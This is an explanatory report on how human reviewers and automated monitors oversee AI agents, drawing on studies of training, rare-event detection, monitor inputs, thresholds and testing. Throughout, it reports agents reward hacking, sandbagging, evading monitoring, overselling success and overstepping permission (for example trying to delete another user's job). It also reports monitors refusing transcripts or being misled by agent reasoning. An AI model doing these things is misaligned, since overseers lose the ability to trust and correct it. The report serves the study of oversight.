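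The best evidence for specific questions comes from a laboratory study of programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks to complete with a programming agent. The researchers controlled the agent's code, which was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and contained a "silent defect", a mistake that the tests didn't catch, in the other two. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though they knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

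In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the defect, they had done something beyond running the required tests. In 23 cases, their checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five cases, they had this evidence but didn't see what it meant.

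In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed this mistake, but testing a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. A criterion such as "test every requirement separately" would have pointed participants to the refund test. The defects were coding mistakes, not unauthorised actions, but a reviewer reading a plausible transcript also has to work out which part to examine.

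Clear criteria are unlikely to be enough for harder cases. Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors a definition of sabotage, examples of it and a list of things that didn't count, and the auditors still did little better than guessing. In one research record, four of the five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, but none found either of the other two. Between the half-hour report and the final one, auditors identified 19 flaws they had missed but dropped 11 they had at least partly identified. A form that required an answer to every question and kept the earlier answers might help auditors miss and drop fewer flaws, although nobody has tested one.

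### Examples and knowledge of the work

Labelled examples show reviewers how the criteria apply. Pairs are probably the most useful, such as the same deletion with and without the user's permission, because they show which detail changes the label. The set also needs innocent transcripts that look suspicious, or reviewers will learn to flag anything unusual.

Research on lie detection gives some idea of how much people gain from learning what to look for, though it involves people judging other people, not AI agents. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 controlled studies and found that training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, which means the average trained person does better than about 63% of untrained people. Training helped people recognise lies (0.42) but made almost no difference to how well they recognised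 true statements (0.06). Training based on what people said worked better than training based on body language or feedback alone.

The result for content is the relevant one for transcripts, which contain words and actions but no faces. Teaching people what to look for could plausibly help a little. But the clues in those courses came from human liars, and there's no good reason to expect the same clues in a language model's lies. In other respects, transcripts should be easier to judge, because a reviewer can compare an agent's claim with the tool results if the record is complete, while someone judging a person's lie often has only the statement.

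Knowledge of the work may matter more than experience with agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests recruiting reviewers who know the subject over people who use agents a lot. A short course won't turn a beginner into an advanced programmer, so better review depends partly on hiring and on sending each transcript to someone who understands it.

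The value of human knowledge may shrink as models learn more. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the people had probably helped by knowing things the model didn't.

Most of that advantage disappeared in their own first study, for which they recruited 192 people online to answer difficult questions outside their expertise, with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but it didn't improve their accuracy overall. Teaching reviewers to consider the opposite conclusion might likewise help them catch more bad cases, but a company would need to check how it affected their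 judgements of innocent ones.

### Practice with feedback

Reviewers who approve a bad transcript usually don't find out about their mistake, so ordinary work teaches them little about what they miss. Experience without this feedback may even make people more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers' approval rate for agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience.

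The silent-defect study has the most encouraging result for feedback. Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. Each round included one silent defect.

| How far participants got with the silent defect | Before feedback (36 cases) | After feedback (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
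| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked about as often as before, but they seem to have become better at choosing what to check and understanding the results. Greater suspicion can't fully explain the improvement, because they had to fix the defect, not just report that something was wrong.

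But everyone received the feedback, so there is no untrained group for comparison. Participants may have improved because they were used to the interface, or because they now knew that the tasks contained traps. One participant said so in an interview. The types of task also came in the same order in both rounds, so an attentive participant could have guessed where the next hidden defect was. The near-doubling is a good reason to run a controlled trial, but it doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

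The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study worked on much harder material and did not improve with feedback, but each did too few audits to rule out a moderate benefit.

The two results may differ partly because the auditors got less practice. An auditor spent 90 minutes on a research project and learned the answer once, while a participant in the programming study could see the results of three tasks after perhaps half an hour. The flaws in one research project may also teach an auditor little about those in the next. New reviewers might therefore learn faster if they started with many short extracts with known answers before moving on to complete transcripts. Shenoy and colleagues point out that a permanent team could get far more practice than their auditors did, including on records created for training.

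The largest relevant trial, which is about phishing emails and not agents, suggests that sending a short online training module to everyone who uses an agent would do very little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to receive either no training or one of several types, which appeared on a page when an employee fell for a simulated email. Trained employees' failure rate was only about 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained employees. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page.

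Employees reading email, like developers approving prompts, are trying to get something else done and see many harmless cases. The trial is therefore good evidence that a training module would not change the 97% approval rate. It is much weaker evidence about people whose whole job is to review transcripts, because they would have paid time to study and a reason to concentrate.

### A test with known answers

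Managers can't identify good reviewers by asking them how sure they are. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had failed to fix a silent defect. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after they saw their results. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

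Reviewers should have to pass a test on transcripts with known answers before doing real work. The test should include plenty of innocent transcripts, some of them odd-looking, so that no one can pass by flagging everything. Every candidate should also get cases of similar difficulty. In the programming study, the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the choice of cases could easily hide a large difference in skill.

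A short test can screen out candidates who miss nearly everything, but it is too imprecise to rank those who pass. If a candidate catches 14 of 20 bad transcripts, a standard 95% interval for their true detection rate runs from about 48% to 85%. A better estimate requires results collected over months of work.

Reviewers seem to have some sense of how well they performed, even though their confidence is a poor guide. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the task where they had fixed the defect. A company could ask reviewers to mark the transcripts they checked less thoroughly than usual and send those to someone else.

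### Planted cases and the problem of rarity

A reviewer who passes the test will see misbehaviour much less often on the job than in the test. Research on visual search suggests that this alone will make people miss more of it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

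*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), a later paper by the same group, found that people had become less willing to say that a target was there, but no worse at telling the images apart. Several attempts to correct this reluctance failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into the next stretch of rare targets.

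*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in 125 people who had just finished training to search bags. They detected a larger share of threats when threats were common, so training had not removed the effect of rarity. They also did better on rare threats after a short period of frequent ones than before it. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags, which tests screeners and keeps them expecting to find something.

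Planted transcripts could be used to measure how often reviewers detect misbehavior by agents, as the previous section described, and they would also make bad cases less rare. The gap between the browser game's players and Anthropic's testers is some evidence that what reviewers expect to find matters when they review agents too.

The comparison with visual search has limits. A screener looks at a bag for a few seconds and knows what a gun looks like, while a reviewer may spend ten minutes working out whether a user gave permission. Planted cases may make reviewers more willing to flag, which would also produce more false alarms, but they won't teach reviewers to understand the work. Feedback would also need to come quickly, because alertness may not last. In the programming study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct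 task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is only suggestive.

Planting enough cases to change what reviewers expect could take a lot of work. At the imagined company, only 8 of the 1,008 transcripts that reviewers open each day contain misbehaviour. To raise that share to 10%, the company would have to plant 103 bad transcripts every day. Cutting the monitor's false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 7.4% without any planting. For this company, a better monitor would do more than anything in the training programme to make bad cases common.

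Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted case should be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. For example, reviewers who can recognise the planted cases could catch all of them while missing the real ones.

### Volume and length

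Training can plausibly fix unclear criteria and some gaps in knowledge, because a teacher can provide what the reviewer lacks. It probably can't solve the problems caused by the volume of work, the rarity of misbehaviour or the length of transcripts. Even a well-trained reviewer has limited hours and gets tired.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of two monitors for the same agent, one that sends its human reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and likely to approve a malicious one that the first would have read carefully. The paper models this problem and doesn't test it on people, but in Anthropic's tester study, detection dropped over long sessions, which is consistent with the idea.

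Limits on shifts and caseloads are meant to protect reviewers' attention, but nobody has established what they should be for reading transcripts. A company could find its own limits by plotting the detection rate for planted cases against the hours a reviewer has worked or the transcripts they have read that day, and setting the limit before the rate starts to fall. It would also have to stop rewarding speed. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time went into the repair, but a reviewer with a target of ten transcripts an hour would have little chance to follow up a doubt.

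At high volume, careful reading soon requires more reviewers than a company can afford. At ten minutes each, the imagined company's 1,008 flagged transcripts would take 168 hours a day to read, or 21 people reading for eight hours without a break. The 108 transcripts left by the lower false-alarm rate would take 18 hours a day. Limiting reviewers' caseloads without adding staff or reducing flags would leave some transcripts unread.

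Better displays could make long agent records easier to review, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested one in a controlled experiment. Twelve employees who hadn't taken part in the team's earlier studies judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half of its answers were wrong. For half of the questions, participants saw the ordinary record of steps and screenshots. For the rest, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, marked as met, unknown or contradicted, along with the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence.

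| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting two more right answers. Participants also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real improvement, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. But the results don't support the idea that a tidier record helps people catch more wrong answers.

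An earlier study by the same team suggests why people may trust a tidy record too much. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Overall, participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, although the questions differed between the two displays.

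The researchers prepared the new display by hand, following the agent's own account of what it had done, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Any tool that shortens transcripts can leave out or misreport the one step that matters, and even a well-trained reviewer who relies on the short version will probably miss it.

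## Building and testing an automated monitor

A better monitor would give the imagined company's reviewers far less to read. To build one, the company has to decide what to flag, collect labelled cases, choose the monitor's inputs and the type of program, set a threshold, and test the result on new cases. Errors in the first two steps are the hardest to notice later because they carry over into the final test.

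### What to flag

The monitor in Claude Code works from written criteria, much as a human reviewer would. Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules for what to block, including destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A short list of exceptions allows harmless actions that match a rule, such as installing a package the project already lists as required. Companies can edit the rules and name the systems they trust.

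The difficult criteria are about permission. Anthropic tells the monitor to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised the agent to cancel a job, but perhaps not that job, which could have belonged to a colleague.

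Even with written criteria, a monitor may accept a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a project) as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history, which the request doesn't authorise. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The company also has to decide which actions the monitor can skip. Anthropic's monitor doesn't check when the agent reads files or edits those inside the project, partly because version control keeps a record of the edits. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which the monitor missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of these were file edits that the monitor never checked, so a better classifier would not have caught them. The 81% figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's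 own because it comes from a second-hand account of an unusually hard test.

Different definitions can also produce very different measurements. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three benchmarks. Its examples include agents reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions. METR counts a run as reward hacking only if the agent tried to bypass or ignore the task's constraints, and puts awareness of being tested and hard-coded answers in a separate category. A monitor built to one definition could score poorly against the other.

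### Collecting labelled cases

Real misbehaviour is hard to collect, even for an organisation looking for it. In October 2025, METR released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. To find reward hacking, the team looked for odd scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used some automated classification, then checked each hit by hand. They found 103 unprompted examples.

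METR found no severe unprompted sandbagging, so it instructed models to sandbag. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that they had been told to sabotage the task, which would have revealed the sandbagging, so METR had another model edit out those remarks. The sandbagging in the resulting transcripts is still often obvious. Real sandbagging might look like the work of a weaker model, so a good score on these transcripts may overstate what a monitor can do.

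Transcripts labeled innocent need checking too. METR reviewed 1,014 of them and presumed that another 8,229 were innocent, though it expected 6% of those to be mislabeled. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabeled transcripts, so it would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6% on the unreviewed set. METR scored its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

Another approach is to build matched pairs of responses to the same request, one misbehaving and one innocent, so that a monitor can't do well just by recognising risky topics. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,505 such pairs. For the hardest category, in which a model games the task's specification, the researchers kept a case only if two experts independently agreed on it. This produces clean labels but leaves out disputed cases, so a monitor's score shows little about how it would handle a case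 where the agent's permission is unclear.

A program can sometimes label cases without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), an agent had to match orders with delivery records and could see its score, which was the share of orders in its report marked complete. It could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the report or marking orders complete without evidence. A program replayed each run, reversed any such step and recalculated the score. If the score fell, the step had inflated it. The method is precise, but it only works for tricks the designer thought of, and it doesn't distinguish deliberate cheating from confusion.

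### What the monitor sees

A monitor can do worse when it has more to read. Anthropic hides the agent's prose and tool results from its monitor. When Anthropic put them back, the monitor did worse on overeager actions. Hiding the user's messages along with the prose and tool results gave the lowest miss rate, but the monitor then blocked things users had plainly asked for. The design Anthropic chose keeps the user's messages, but if a command names a job that the user never mentioned, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

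Extra context can hurt partly because an agent's explanation may persuade the monitor. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five monitoring strategies across five models and two types of task, and found that the agent's reasoning could mislead monitors about reward hacking. The best strategy on average was "blind debate", in which the judging model reads other models' arguments about a transcript but not the transcript itself. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUROC by 0.31, while GPT-5 needed only to read the transcript directly. A company that changes the model behind its monitor may therefore have to choose the monitor's inputs again.

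METR ran into a similar problem after hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Its investigators used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent it was reviewing.

The agent's reasoning is still valuable when misbehaviour leaves no other trace. In METR's tests on MALT, hiding the reasoning from monitors made them worse at detecting sandbagging. It made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows up in the agent's code, although few of the reward hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide. A company worried about both could run one monitor on actions and another on reasoning. Anthropic describes the two as complementary.

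Even accurate, relevant evidence can lead a weak monitor to raise more false alarms. Kezendirane gave a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, a list of exactly how each action had changed the orders. With the list, the model caught 13 of 14 attempts to cheat, up from 10, but it also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures, up from 10. The more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised no more false alarms with the list than without it, but it caught 6 of the attempts, compared with 10 under the same instructions without the list.

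Monitors are also less reliable on long transcripts. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used runs from *SHADE-Arena* in which an agent reads a user's email and pays what she owes her friends. They padded the runs with harmless emails and file searches, and compared innocent versions with versions containing a violation, such as paying from a budget the user had ruled out. Monitors rated each run's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings separated the two kinds of run reasonably well in shorter transcripts, but the gap between them nearly vanished beyond 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In some long transcripts, monitors rated the innocent runs as more suspicious than those with violations.

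The researchers then split the job between two models. One extracted the relevant facts into a ledger, and the other judged only the ledger. For most types of violation, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points. But the comparison favoured the ledger, because the extracting model had separate instructions for each type of violation, while the ordinary monitor had one general prompt, which told it that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious. Better instructions could explain some of the improvement, and all the results come from one synthetic task. A ledger can also leave out the crucial point, as can a shortened record given to a human reviewer. For one type of violation, the ledger's neutral wording sometimes hid what was wrong from the second model.

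Long transcripts can cause monitors to miss misbehaviour as well as raise false alarms. Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), cited by Kezendirane, found that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. METR's monitors read transcripts in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in each to explain the task. This keeps each reading short, but the monitor may overlook misbehaviour spread across several chunks, and every chunk is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of 20-chunk transcripts that contain no misbehaviour.

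### Choosing the kind of monitor

The simplest monitor is a set of fixed rules, which may also be the best monitor for known tricks. Kezendirane compared a two-rule check with language models on the same 60 runs.

| Monitor | Attempts to cheat caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, checklist prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 8B, two-question prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two-question prompt | 9 | 1 |
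| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Honest failures are a hard test for a monitor because they can leave the same gap between an agent's score and its real progress as cheating does. They are also far more common than cheating, so a monitor that can't tell the two apart will flood its reviewers with false alarms.

Changing the prompt for Llama, the small model, only exchanged misses for false alarms. Gemini did better on the same inputs, with an AUROC of 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93) against 0.64 (0.53 to 0.77) for Llama with the two-question prompt. The intervals overlap, and fourteen attempts are too few to measure the difference well. Still, in this task, using a more capable model looks more promising than further work on the small model's prompt.

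*AutoMonitor-Bench* tested 22 prompted models and also found that those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The correlation is only moderate, so a buyer can find models that do fairly well on both measures. Requiring a monitor to quote evidence for each flag reduced misses on open safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. Most of the test material is answers, code and reasoning, so the results may not apply to long agent runs.

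Developers can fine-tune a monitor by training it further on labelled examples. This can make it excellent at spotting the kinds of misbehaviour it was trained on but worse at spotting other kinds. Yang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model (4 billion parameters) on insecure code and similar violations. Its miss rate on new examples of that kind fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But the fine-tuned model missed 86% of the cases in which a model had gamed a coding task.

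The monitor trained on the full set of 153,581 examples still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% for the model before fine-tuning. A company that tested this monitor only on the types of misbehaviour in the training data would think fine-tuning had greatly improved it.

The training data also has to include innocent cases. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for individual findings, it learned to manufacture alarming results or state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and making half the training cases innocent. The small model then matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure. A monitor rewarded only for catching misbehaviour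 could plausibly learn the same bad habits, although it would read transcripts rather than question models.

Probes, the small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, are the cheapest way to get beyond what the agent writes. While a model runs, its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers. Goodfire took simple synthetic coding examples and found a direction in this space that accompanies reward hacking, using a method called difference in means:

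direction = average activations when cheating − average activations when not cheating

The team scored a new list of activations by multiplying each number by the matching number in this direction and adding up the results. To check what the direction represented, they looked for ordinary internet text that scored highly. They found passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests and about a machine-learning system that hid information to cheat.

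Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they also work well outside their training data. A probe can run alongside the agent with little extra computation, whereas a second language model has to process everything again. But Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so independent tests would be useful. A company that rents a model usually can't see its activations, so it can't run probes on them. And a signal associated with cheating may not appear when an agent believes it has permission, as is the case in many overeager actions.

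### Setting the threshold with two checks

Anthropic's monitor decides in two stages whether to block a command. The first check is cautious and gives a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is no, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model reads the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. The two checks differ only in the last instruction, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation.

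| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 ordinary calls, the first check flags 850 and the second clears 810 of those, which leaves 40 wrongly blocked. The second check thus removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also wrongly clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the first check caught. It runs only on calls the first one flagged, so it can't catch anything the first one missed, and adding it can only raise the miss rate.

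The overall rates are products of the rates at each stage:

detection rate = 93.4% × 89% ≈ 83%

false-alarm rate = 8.5% × 4.7% ≈ 0.4%

The first check is about 11 times as likely to flag an overeager action as an ordinary one. Using both checks raises that ratio to about 208. If one action in 10,000 were overeager, the share of flagged actions that were actually overeager would rise from about 0.1% with the first check alone to about 2% with both.

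In a session with 100 checked actions, the first check alone would wrongly block eight or nine, and many users would probably turn the monitor off. Using both checks reduces the average to 0.4. For a rare, irreversible action, such as deleting a live database, a company might reasonably accept the higher false-alarm rate and use the first check alone. Anthropic's system also limits how often an agent can retry by handing control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

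With only 52 overeager actions, the size of this tradeoff is uncertain too. The second check lost five or six of the first check's catches, so the share it loses could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 23%. The 95% interval for the first check's miss rate is about 2% to 17%, which overlaps with the full process's interval of 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about 600 real overeager actions to estimate a miss rate of 17% to within three percentage points.

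METR based its threshold on the false-alarm rate its researchers had time to handle during an evaluation, which it estimated at about 5%. Its monitors gave scores from 0 to 10 but rarely used the numbers in between, which makes a threshold hard to adjust. If nearly every transcript scores 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 7 to 4 barely changes which transcripts are flagged.

### Testing on cases the monitor has not seen

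Developers need to set aside some labelled cases for testing the finished monitor. Anthropic tuned its first check on its set of real overeager actions, apparently the same 52 it reports results on, so the 6.6% miss rate may be an underestimate. The company also used that set to compare options for what the monitor should read.

METR's best monitor on MALT in 2025 was GPT-5, with an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detection rates were 87% and 78%, respectively. METR put little effort into the prompts. Some misses were surprisingly basic. In one run, the agent changed the clock used for scoring to make its program appear a thousand times faster, and a monitor using o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero.

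Hall and Thompson repeated the tests in October 2026 with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The gain on reward hacking may not come from the newer models. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the rerun, GPT-5 itself caught 98%. Differences in the set-up or the choice of transcripts could explain that result. Much of MALT has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen it in training.

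A 5% false-alarm rate is manageable in an evaluation but not in a large business. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches at scale, a precision of 40%. This ratio depends on how often agents misbehave, and there is now some evidence about that from real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% and severe overselling of success in about 2%, possibly with some overlap.

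If 2% of 100,000 transcripts contained misbehaviour, a monitor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 1,960 transcripts and raise 4,900 false alarms. At the imagined company, where only 10 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, the same monitor would catch nearly all of the 10 but raise about 5,000 false alarms.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these monitors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. The estimate works because a company can correct for the monitor's known errors:

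base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the same monitor flags 6.9% of sessions, the formula gives a base rate of about 2%. But the base rate would be about 3% if the true false-alarm rate were 4%, and about 1% if it were 6%. To measure rare misbehaviour this way, the company needs a very accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate, which means having people check a large number of innocent transcripts.

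Some models refuse to review transcripts. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to audit them when Hall and Thompson used METR's original prompt, although the researchers suspected that different wording would have worked. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any of the shorter transcripts involving payments that resembled money laundering, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with the crime. A test should count refusals as misses unless another monitor takes over. Otherwise, a model could refuse the worst cases and still score well.

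The hardest test for a monitor is a trick that nobody has described to it. Kezendirane created one in which the agent completed orders that weren't part of the task, which raised the share marked complete. In 25 new runs, Gemini flagged none, even with a prompt that defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. It usually mentioned the extra work in its explanation but didn't classify it as manipulation.

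The small Llama model, given the full record of actions, flagged all 25 of these runs and none of 25 similar honest failures. But every explanation it gave was wrong. It reported that the agent had removed required orders, so a reviewer who received one of these flags would look for the removal, find nothing and quite possibly dismiss a real case. Tests should therefore score the monitor's explanations as well as its flags, at least when people will use them. A good result at launch won't necessarily last, because new kinds of misbehaviour will keep appearing and an agent may try to get past the monitor.

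### What human labels can't reveal

People do much of the work in building an automated monitor. They write the criteria, label the cases, settle disagreements and read the monitor's mistakes. METR's contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 transcripts for MALT. If each review took ten minutes, that would be about 450 hours of work, or 900 if two people had to judge every transcript. Labellers, like reviewers, need to know the subject.

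If human labels are the only standard, a test can't show that the monitor catches misbehaviour that people miss. Suppose 100 transcripts contain misbehaviour and the labellers find 60 of them. One monitor flags 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40. A second monitor flags the same 54, plus 30 of the 40 that the labellers missed. Measured against the labels, both have a detection rate of 90%, and the second looks worse because its 30 extra catches count as false alarms. Their true detection rates are 54% and 84%.

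The company could recover those 30 by having people recheck every transcript that the second monitor flagged and the labellers passed. This is probably the best use of experienced reviewers' time during development, because each disagreement exposes an error by either the monitor or the labellers. But nobody would recheck the 10 bad transcripts that both missed.

Other search methods can find some misbehavior that monitors miss, and METR discovered obvious reward hacking this way. Sandbagging is harder to find because a single transcript may contain no sign of it. METR suggests comparing an agent's performance across tasks, which could reveal a pattern that no labeller would see in one run.

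Planted cases, like the flaws used in Shenoy and colleagues' study, avoid the problem, but they cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that the person planting them thought of.

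## Keeping reviewers and monitors accurate over time

A reviewer's qualifying test and a monitor's final test both measure accuracy on a single day, using cases collected earlier. The accuracy of either can drift afterward because the reviewer or monitor changes, the agents change, or the mix of cases changes.

| What changed | Example for reviewers | Example for monitors |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer | Reviewers start flagging milder conduct as serious cases become rare | A provider replaces the model behind the monitor |
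| The agents | A new agent writes down less of its reasoning, so reviewers have less to compare with its actions | A new agent finds a trick that the monitor's instructions don't mention |
| The mix of cases | Reviewers who know web programming start receiving database work | Sessions get longer, so a threshold set on short ones produces more false alarms |

*No Time Like the Present* (2022), a paper on moderating online comments, distinguishes changes in what moderators consider abusive from changes in the comments that arrive. The distinction is useful for agents too. If a company decides in June that agents may no longer install software without asking, it has to relabel some transcripts that it correctly labelled innocent in May. If agents just start installing software more often, the labels are still right, but the threshold and the workload may need to change.

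### Reviewers' standards when bad cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) reports seven studies of how people's standards shift. In the first, participants saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and decided whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers kept the mix the same for one group and made blue dots rarer for the other. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call purple dots blue.

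The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. People saw neutral faces as threatening when threatening ones became rare, and they judged harmless research proposals unethical when unethical ones became rare. Neither warning participants about the effect nor paying them to resist it prevented it. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found a similar shift in judgements of what counts as mental illness, though the effects were small.

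A reviewer whose company's agents improved over a year might therefore start to flag clumsy but authorised work. The opposite happened in the visual search experiments, where people missed more targets when targets were rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback affects which way people shift. People who learn after each case whether they were right tend to become more reluctant to report a rare target, while those who get no feedback tend to become more willing.

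*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 outcomes from visual search studies, likewise found that feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets. This shift grew roughly in proportion to the drop in prevalence. But most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, and few went below 1%. At the imagined company, only 0.8% of the transcripts that reviewers open contain misbehaviour, so we can only guess at the size of any shift there.

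Reviewers need feedback to learn, but these results suggest that feedback on mostly innocent cases could teach them to judge cases innocent by default. One solution is to include more misbehaviour in the cases that come with feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. Labellers also got feedback on images with known answers, which were mixed in with the rest. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the known images showed one than when only 20% did.

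Asking for a probability instead of yes or no also reduced misses. The researchers could then compare people's probabilities with the truth on the known images and correct their other answers for any tendency to guess too low. A company could correct reviewers' suspicion ratings in the same way, although judging a cell takes seconds and has a clear right answer, unlike many questions about what a user authorised.

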